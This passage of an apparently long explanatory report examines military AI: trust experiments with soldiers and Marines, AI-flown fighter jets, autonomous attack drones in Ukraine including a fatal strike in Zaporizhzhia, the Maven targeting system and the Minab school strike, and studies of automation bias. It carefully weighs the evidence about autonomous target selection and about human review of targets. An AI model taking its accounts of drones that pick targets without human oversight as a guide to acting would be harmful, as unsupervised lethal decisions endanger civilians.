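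The laboratory also looked for physical signs of trust. In *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023) examined about 300 variables from soldiers in a vehicle simulator. Heart rate, breathing, variation in pupil size and some brain signals correlated with trust in the autonomous systems. These are leads for later experiments, because about 15 of 300 variables unrelated to trust would correlate with it by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and heart rate in a tank also rises for many other reasons.

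A Marine Corps experiment tried to create trust instead of detecting it. Yurkovich (2020), in *This Is My Robot*, had 40 infantry Marines play a video game about a small tracked robot that searches buildings. One group believed that they were training the robot by playing. The other group played to learn what the robot could do, and was told that the robot's autonomous software was the best in Silicon Valley. Each Marine then chose whether the robot would search a real building by remote control or autonomously, and did a counting task while it worked.

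In fact the game recorded nothing, and a hidden operator drove the robot. For the first group, he copied choices he had watched each Marine make in the game, such as whether to inspect a box. Marines who asked for remote control were told it was broken and had to use the supposedly autonomous mode.

| | Believed they had trained the robot | Believed it had ready-made software |
|---|---|---|
| Marines | 19 | 21 |
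| Chose autonomous mode | 12 (63%) | 9 (43%) |
| Average trust score, from 1 to 7 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Average glances at the robot's screen | 37.2 | 36.6 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the first group spent significantly longer on the game. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. For the choice of mode, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 10 percentage points in favour of ready-made software to 50 in favour of training. The boast about Silicon Valley may also have raised the second group's trust. No Marine actually trained a robot, so the experiment tested the effect of believing one had done so. Real training might teach users more about a machine's weaknesses.

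Both groups gave fairly high trust scores to a robot that had no autonomy. A questionnaire can record what people believe about a machine, but an army that relies on such scores could approve a system because soldiers like it.

### From safety pilots to uncrewed wingmen

The tests have since shifted from steering the aircraft to finding targets. In tests that ended in April 2026, the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, humans locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights, but the software did so in these tests. This partly answers the criticism about real sensors. But the T-38 was a known target over a test range, so the software did not have to decide whether it was hostile.

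DARPA (2026) reports that learned software is now also flying modified standard F-16s, with pilots aboard who can switch between human and AI control. In Europe, Saab announced in June 2025 that software from the German company Helsing had flown a Gripen E fighter with a safety pilot aboard. The software manoeuvred the jet in mock long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire, so the pilot still decided whether to shoot.

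The US Air Force wants to apply this work to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed wingmen that fly alongside crewed fighters. Two prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. The wingmen will manoeuvre by themselves but take direction from pilots in crewed jets. That direction could mean approving each shot or giving a general order to attack enemy aircraft in an area, which would leave the pilot with much less control. In an Australian test in December 2025, Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with a missile after receiving authorisation from a crewed E-7A radar aircraft.

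After an hour's flight in the X-62A in May 2024, Kendall told the Associated Press, in a report excerpted by Slashdot, that he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons. An hour of well-flown manoeuvres is a reason to trust the software's flying, but it hardly tests how well the software would decide when to launch weapons.

A wingman also lacks the X-62A's last safeguard, a pilot in the cockpit who can take over when a safety trip disengages the software. Its backup controller must therefore keep the aircraft safe until a remote operator can step in or the aircraft lands itself. The US directive on autonomy, in the 2012 wording quoted by Barnes and colleagues, bars a semi-autonomous weapon that loses its communications link from attacking any target that an authorised operator has not already selected.

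## Attack drones in the war in Ukraine

Jamming regularly cuts the radio link between attack drones and their pilots in Ukraine. Many drones can then continue towards a target that the pilot has already picked, much as the 2012 American directive would allow. A smaller number fly without a link to an area and pick a target themselves. A drone of this kind probably killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, but the evidence about what its software selected is incomplete.

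### Who picks the target

In the more common arrangement, a pilot steers a small explosive drone by live video. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, described the procedure in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers. The pilot finds the target, confirms it and switches on a lock, and software flies the drone the rest of the way. The pilot can make small corrections while the link to the drone lasts, and the attack continues if the link fails. Mother Jones (2026) reports that on many drones in this war the software takes over for the last 500 metres.

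The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, works in much the same way. Bondar (2026) explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the software on the drone's ordinary version does not classify what it follows. The drone would pursue an ambulance or a tank if the operator had marked it, so the operator alone chooses the target.

Other drones find their own targets. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where software directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them. Russia's counterpart is the V2U. Bondar reports that those Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no means of communicating with an operator.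 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that such a drone needs only a direction and a description of its target, for example the first warehouse it sees.

| | Lock-on drone | Searching drone |
|---|---|---|
| What people decide before launch | Where to look for a target | The area, the time and the kinds of object to attack |
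| Who picks the particular object | The pilot, from live video | The software, from its own camera |
| Last human decision | Seconds before impact | At launch, possibly an hour or more before impact |
| Effect of jamming the control link | None on the attack after lock-on, but nobody can call it off | None, because there is no link |

Of the two types, only the drone that searches for its own target is an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition. But the same drone can fit both types. A specialist interviewed by UNN describes an operator who guides a drone to the right area and then loses contact, after which the drone looks for the target by itself.

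Drones that search for their own targets are a recent development. In March 2025 CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the Ukrainian battlefield, and in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described drones that generally needed an operator to identify the target. An earlier exception became public only in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports that two years earlier a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten drones towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, but the only evidence for the attack is the manufacturer's account.

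### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the day of the strike, the regional governor reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, according to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

In August, The New York Times published an investigation that relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), they concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would pick the final target, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get round a building beside the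 station and exploded there.

There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia. They carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. However, Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone selects targets, because it could be following a programmed route.

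The case that the drones selected targets themselves rests mainly on the contents of an unencrypted onboard computer. Investigators found pictures of the terrain on it, and code that the Ukrainian experts said showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. The computer was a Jetson Orin, which the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for civilian robotics, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. This shows that the drones could run recognition software, but it does not verify the Ukrainian experts' interpretation of the code.

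The evidence is weaker for the drone that killed the three people. Reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, which Rzeczpospolita says came from earlier attacks. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article, so readers depend on Ukrainian officials for the claim that it carried the same equipment. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target, according to Outlook India.

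Earlier events make the officials' account more plausible. Shortly before the strike, Beskrestnov reported a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He had previously seen this setup only on the V2U, which he says Russia used against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. It is therefore very likely that no pilot controlled the drone on 6 July, and likely that its software could pick out a propane tank. It is unknown whether the software had picked one before the drone hit the wall.

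Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. In Rzeczpospolita's account, Bondar says more cautiously that, if the findings are confirmed, the strike is the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian system. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drones selected the target themselves, but an operator may have redirected them, since V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained modems.

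The headlines also overstate the role of machine selection in the three deaths. People chose the petrol station and made propane tanks part of the target profile. Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 7, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day* (2026) shows that Russia was already attacking petrol stations in several regions in late June. The immediate cause of the deaths was apparently a steering failure, and the drone might have killed more people if it had reached the tanks.

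Bubynets tried to run as the drone came towards her, but no pilot was watching. A pilot could have seen her and refused to continue the attack, although one with orders to hit the station might have carried on.

Residents now hang plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software, and nets cover hundreds of kilometres of road. The sheets may protect the tanks, but a drone that cannot find its target will still crash somewhere with its explosives on board. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, expects Russia to study the drones' mistakes and correct them.

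### The case for letting the drone finish

Jamming disrupts drones most at the end of a flight. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect an area of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so a pilot may lose the video feed just before impact. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones. Hills and buildings block the signal, and a delay of two or three seconds makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit under manual control.

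The people CSIS interviewed put the success rate at about 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. If each drone hits with probability p, independently of the others, a unit needs on average

1 / p

drones for each hit. That is five to ten drones at the lower rates and fewer than one and a half at the higher ones, which roughly agrees with CSIS's estimate that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine.

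These figures date from March 2025 and come from soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. Some of the gain reflects pilots' inexperience, since highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Even so, several military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers, and a much smaller gain would still matter to an army short of pilots. The success rates for locking on measure how often a drone hits the target a pilot chose, not how often a drone searching for its own targets chooses correctly.

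Commanders also want to keep pilots alive. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, in a campaign by the Russian drone unit Rubicon. The article does not identify the brigade, and its losses may not be typical. Evacuating a wounded soldier now takes 24 to 72 hours. Front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some have as little as 30 per cent. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave.

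Software does not have to choose targets if pilots can work from somewhere safer. Fedorov's short-term aim was to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, and his eventual goal was full autonomy. Pilots can also avoid jamming by using a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable. They keep a live picture and can turn the drone away until the last moment. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that cable drones made up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, up from about a fifth.

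However, Bondar notes that the cable's weight reduces the explosive a drone can carry and the time it can fly. A cable is also impractical over 100 miles. The argument from jamming is therefore strongest for long-range attacks and for attacks by more drones than there are pilots to fly them.

Supporters of autonomy also compare drones with artillery. Rzeczpospolita reports that a shell cannot respond to anything after it is fired, whereas a drone can examine the scene until just before impact. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who would accept an artillery barrage on the same spot. But the argument holds only if the software can recognise a reason to stop, and it is weaker when the drone reaches roads that artillery could not have hit.

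The case for acting without human approval is even stronger for drones that intercept other drones. The Cipher Brief describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which needs no human approval for each interception, and argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. The target is an attack drone with nobody aboard. Falling debris can still hurt people, but letting the attack through is usually worse. Not all Ukrainian interceptors work this way. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described a new generation that requires an operator to select the incoming drone and give the order to engage it.

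Official policy is less clear than these examples suggest. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article in a government-linked outlet, says that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets, but that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested target-selecting systems against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that the tests killed no civilians. If Janes's description of the Hornet is right, Ukraine is either making exceptions or interpreting the verification rule very loosely.

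Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. This objection is serious when software proposes the target, but much weaker when a pilot finds a lorry on live video and uses the software only to track it.

### What the pilot can no longer do

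A pilot can call off a drone's attack while the link works. If the link fails after the drone has locked on to a target, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, even if the scene changes. When a drone searches for its own target, people make their last decision at launch.

The difference in time is large. A drone flying at 100 miles an hour covers 500 metres in about 11 seconds and 100 miles in an hour. Suppose that events that ought to stop the attack, such as a family car pulling up beside the target, happen at random about once every ten minutes. The chance of at least one within t minutes of the last human look is

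1 − e^(−t/10)

That is about 2 per cent over 11 seconds and more than 99 per cent over an hour. Some of those cars will have left before the drone arrives, so the chance of hitting one is lower. The searching drone also has its own up-to-date picture of the scene, but nobody checks it for things the software was not built to notice.

A second look also helps the pilot check the choice of target. A pilot who has locked on to a lorry may see red crosses on its side as the drone gets closer. If the link has been lost by then, the drone continues towards a target the pilot chose from further away, often on poor video.

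Soldiers also need a person to surrender to, but that person can be watching through a drone or ground robot. In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry and that the soldiers there had surrendered, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Operators had remotely controlled the robots in a similar operation in December 2024. If operators also controlled the robots in 2026, they could have seen the surrender and held fire. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw only drones on the battlefield and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered.

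The drones in the Bakhmut test sent back no video, so nobody could watch what they did, according to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer. He said that "everything it sees will be killed". His side learned the result only by flying other drones there afterwards. Without a recording, a commander may not find out that a drone hit the wrong people, and investigators may have little evidence except wreckage.

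### Is a choice made before launch enough?

A commander who sends a searching drone can still limit what it attacks, where and when. How much control these limits provide depends on the target.

If the target is a tank in open ground where reconnaissance has found no civilians, the drone might hit a wreck or a decoy instead, which does little harm. It might also attack a friendly tank. The specialist in UNN's report raises this danger for drones that fly long distances alone. Commanders can reduce the risk by keeping their own vehicles out of the area and the search short. Unless the crew tries to surrender, a person who approves the attack beforehand then comes close to choosing the target.

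A lorry on a civilian road is much harder to identify as a military target. Teslova reports that recent Ukrainian attacks targeted supply vehicles on routes linking Russia with southern Ukraine, including Crimea. As with the pick-up truck in the ATLAS demonstration, a lorry's appearance may not show who or what it is carrying. If one lorry in ten on a road is military and a drone attacks the first lorry it detects, it will hit a civilian one nine times out of ten, even if it never mistakes anything else for a lorry. Training the drone to recognise the models an army uses helps only if civilians don't drive the same models.

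Limits on area are also weaker here than for the gun vehicle, because a commander cannot check or close a road 100 miles behind enemy lines. Intelligence may identify a stretch that only the army uses, or hours when civilians stay away, but otherwise someone needs to examine each lorry before the attack. Even a pilot may not be able to tell what the lorry is carrying, but can at least follow it to a depot or let it go.

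Choosing the area and time of an attack is not enough when the target is a person. The soldiers near Bakhmut may have been alone in a zone where everyone was a combatant, so the drones may have spared civilians only because none were there. But a soldier may be wounded or surrender after the drone has left, which is part of the Red Cross case for banning autonomous weapons that target people. A drone programmed to attack everything it detects has no instruction to spare a wounded or surrendering soldier.

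## Project Maven and the 2026 strikes on Iran

Ukrainian pilots who lock drones onto targets have usually found those targets on live video, whereas American commanders increasingly work from target lists that software has helped to assemble. Their main tool is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that US forces used in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first day of the war, American missiles killed more than 150 people at a primary school in Minab. The main known cause is an outdated intelligence record. Officials also blame too much reliance on Maven, but there is no public evidence that machine-learning software misclassified the school as a military building.

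### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project's history. The first detectors went to Somalia within the year, and operators there soon disconnected them.

Manson explains why in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software examined each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered as it found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. It also labelled far too much. The project sent someone to work beside the analysts and adjust the display. One choice was whether to mark a person with a box or with a solid blob that could hide a weapon on their shoulder. During a later raid, the software found someone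 in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, though more than half of its detections were still wrong.

Google supplied some of the early software, but after employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. The data-analysis company Palantir then built the interface that became the Maven Smart System, usually called Maven. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to Maven in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

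Maven now includes two kinds of machine-learning model. Computer-vision models label objects in images, and large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, help users ask questions about the data and develop courses of action. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that the language models speed up the steps after targets are found in images but do not find the targets themselves. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the language models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. Showing a database record on a map or passing a request to a commander requires no machine learning, so a mistake that passes through Maven may not come from a machine-learning model.

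### One target, from image to approval

In a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, software scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

A real attack normally involves more people. Suppose a satellite photographs an enemy missile launcher beside a warehouse. *Building the Tech Coalition* (CSIS and Probasco, 2024) describes what the software does next, and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) lists the people who traditionally take part. The order can vary.

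1. The detector draws a yellow box around the launcher, and an imagery specialist or intelligence analyst checks the label.
2. A targeteer, a specialist in selecting targets, considers what destroying the launcher would achieve and where it belongs on the list.
3. Analysts may vet the target, which means checking the intelligence behind it. Specialists in civilian harm may also map who lives and works nearby. Neither check is compulsory.
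4. A military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be lawful.
5. Maven ranks the available weapons by measures such as distance and time to strike, and an operator compares them.
6. A commander decides whether to attack.
7. A crew launches the weapon, and analysts later assess the damage.

Only the first check mainly concerns the detector's output. The others rely heavily on records of who uses a site and what is next to it. If the target is a building, the commander learns almost nothing about who is inside by confirming that the box contains a building.

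### How well it recognised tanks

Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers identified tanks with 84 per cent accuracy and Maven with about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. Nordot repeats these figures, which are now nearly three years old and do not include how often Maven labelled other objects as tanks.

Later accounts are less precise. In August 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps, which developed much of the system through exercises, gave Maven a "C". AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that the corps checks the software's labels with its analysts every 90 days. Cogbill said each result improved on the last, but gave no percentages.

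Probasco found that the soldiers also worked with developers when changing weather reduced accuracy, and sometimes switched algorithms off. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, engineers retrained the detectors overnight on pictures of the tank columns heading for Kyiv.

False detections can still create a lot of work. The website *The world this wiki* reports about ten per square kilometre in Ukraine, but gives no date or details of the test. If that is right, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce about 1,000 false detections for someone to reject.

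### What is known about its use in Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the White House later counted more than 13,000 in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, within the range of 300 to 500 that Al-Monitor (2026) reports for the period after the first three weeks.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, confirmed in March that his forces were using AI tools to sift data. According to RTÉ, he said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. CENTCOM did not name the tools, but Manson and other reporters identified them as Maven and Claude.

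It is less clear how much AI contributed to the first day's total. CSIS calls 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Manson cautions that the number is not necessarily a result of AI, since it also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were ready and how many targets planners had chosen beforehand. There is better evidence that Maven sped up the preparation of lists of proposed targets. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff had spent hours on this work in past conflicts, but that it largely took minutes with Maven.

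### How long could anyone look?

If k people approve targets around the clock and N targets need a decision each day, the average time for each is

t = 1,440k / N minutes

If ten people working around the clock approve 1,000 targets a day, they have an average of 14.4 minutes for each target. The number of approvers is an assumption, and the time per target rises in proportion to it. The table also includes 400 targets a day, a typical pace later in the war, and 5,000 a day, the capacity GZERO Media reports.

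| Approvers on duty throughout | 400 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 5 | 18 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 | 36 minutes | 14.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 20 | 72 minutes | 28.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| 50 | 3 hours | 72 minutes | 14.4 minutes |

Careful review further reduces the time available for each proposal. If approvers reject half of all proposals, they must examine 2,000 to approve 1,000, which cuts the time for each from 14.4 minutes to 7.2. If two of the ten approvers must also examine each proposal separately, the time falls to 3.6 minutes.

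However, people could have approved many of the first day's targets earlier. Ten approvers who spread 1,000 targets over ten days would have 144 minutes for each, so the arithmetic cannot show that anyone was rushed. But officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said that the order for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets.

Probasco reports that the Army has wanted to reach a much faster pace of 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets that people choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

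### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds on 28 February. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International's count of 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead.

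The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and by 2018 it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch, both visible in satellite images. A reviewer with a recent image would probably have become suspicious in less than 14 minutes.

One analyst noticed the changes in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Nobody corrected the database, so the site kept its military classification.

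Later checks might have caught the error. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, did not review the site. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting. Sources also told CNN that the databases contained warnings that some Iranian target records were badly out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway for "expediency". Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* repeats that account and adds that the decision contributed directly to the attack on the school.

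The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and CENTCOM received the findings in April. By early July the military had still not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the investigation replaced that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. One of CNN's sources disputed this, saying both could have gone ahead together. According to UA.News' *Iranian diplomat says US has not apologized for Minab school strike*, the findings were still unpublished in late October and Washington had not directly accepted responsibility.

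In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in the city of Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

The evidence connects Maven to the strike. The site was in Maven under its old classification and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Their reliance resembles automation bias, except that they apparently trusted the software to make a check it was not designed to make.

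Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted by Air Force Times also blamed people and the stale data they had supplied. This is compatible with the investigators' account, in which people misclassified the site, Maven carried the error forward, and some users assumed the software would have caught it. The public evidence does not show whether a learned model helped rank the site.

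CNN's account slightly weakens the case against the software. If commanders saw a warning that the records were old and approved the strikes anyway, another warning from Maven might not have stopped them. But a general notice about old records is easier to dismiss than a message that a particular target has a football pitch. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has caught some anomalies.

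### More time to think, or more targets?

Advocates of decision-support systems argue that they free people to use their judgment. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven until 2021, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison does not show whether the smaller cell made fewer mistakes about civilians.

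More software might also protect civilians directly. NDTV describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. One member of the Maven team argued that ten civilians killed by an American drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had adopted Maven's software sooner. Nobody can test that claim now, but a tool for finding reasons not to strike is at least meant to address the right problem.

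Critics predict that people will approve the software's proposals faster than they can examine them. An officer quoted in Manson's book was in the loop but contributed little. He described agreeing with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media adds that he could see little about why the system had flagged each target.

Accounts of Israel's target-generating systems in Gaza describe even faster approval. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. In +972 Magazine, the journalist Yuval Abraham described the Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. In his 2024 article on Lavender, Israeli intelligence officers said that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians and was wrong in about one case in ten. One officer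 said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed, one officer could approve 1,000 people in under six hours. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts are required to examine each target independently, but the officers were describing what they did in practice.

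Whether Maven gives analysts more time to study each target depends on how commanders use the time it saves. Suppose an analyst spends 100 minutes on a target, 97 gathering data and 3 studying it, in the proportions Cukor described. If software cuts the gathering to 7 minutes, the analyst can study that target for 93 minutes, or process ten targets in the same 100 minutes and still study each for only 3. On the first day of the strikes on Iran, the order for an overwhelming assault favoured processing more targets.

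Militaries can have good reasons to choose speed, especially against mobile launchers. General Chris Donahue, who expanded the use of Maven to help Ukraine, told Manson that adversaries would force the choice on the United States. The case for speed is much weaker when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years.

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that armies cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. He wants allied governments to agree on which judgments must remain human, and to use AI to improve review as well as speed up targeting. He points out that a lawful strike may still be unwise, for example if it turns an ally or a local community against the attacker, and that no fixed rule settles such cases.

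Commanders can protect the time for these judgments by setting it first and letting it limit the number of targets. If they require m minutes for each review, k approvers on duty at all times can handle at most 1,440k / m targets a day. Ten approvers who spend 30 minutes on each target could handle 480 a day, which is close to the upper end of the later pace in Iran. Reviewing 1,000 a day would take 21 approvers.

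## Experiments on people who check a machine's identifications

Armed forces often rely on a person to catch the mistakes of target-recognition software before anyone acts on them. Experiments suggest that this does not always work. In one simulated drone task, people reversed two-thirds of their own judgments when a machine contradicted them at random. In another experiment, officer cadets at a simulated remote gun seemed to ignore the software's labels. People tend to defer to a machine when they cannot check its answer and believe it is better at the task than they are.

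### How people misjudge a machine's advice

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) calls commission and omission. An analyst makes an error of commission by approving a strike on a farm lorry because the software labelled it a missile launcher, and an error of omission by overlooking a launcher because the software put no box around it.

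Complacency develops more slowly. According to Feldman and colleagues, routine use builds trust until the user hands responsibility to the system and pays attention to something else. Accurate software can make this worse. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation-bias errors among people whose software was always highly accurate than among those whose software varied in accuracy.

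People who only monitor a system also lose track of what is happening around it, as Hawley observed of Patriot crews, so they have little to check a sudden alert against. Fatigue adds to the problem. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searched for undersea threats with and without automatic cues. The cues did not improve detection when participants were alert. Fatigue did not reduce detection with the cues, but it made participants more confident in their false alarms.

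The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Professionals make both errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites studies in which judges disregarded helpful software advice on bail and doctors changed correct diagnoses to match a machine's. It also cites a review that found that underreliance on AI is more common than overreliance.

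### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and some features were partly or completely hidden. After each answer, a supposed teammate gave a recommendation, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The instructions presented the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst,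 and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation and their first answer was final.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Because there were two possible answers and the advice was wrong half the time, the teammate's advice differed from about half of all first answers, regardless of the participant's accuracy. Participants therefore switched to the teammate's answer in at most 46 per cent of disagreements.

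How often participants followed the AI depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

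People who got all five practice rounds wrong switched after more than 25 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. The skilled participants followed a well-tested AI more often (about 20 per cent of the time) than an untested one (16 per cent).

Half of the advice was right, so switching an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by following a teammate. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of who trusts it wrongly.

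### A robot that answered at random

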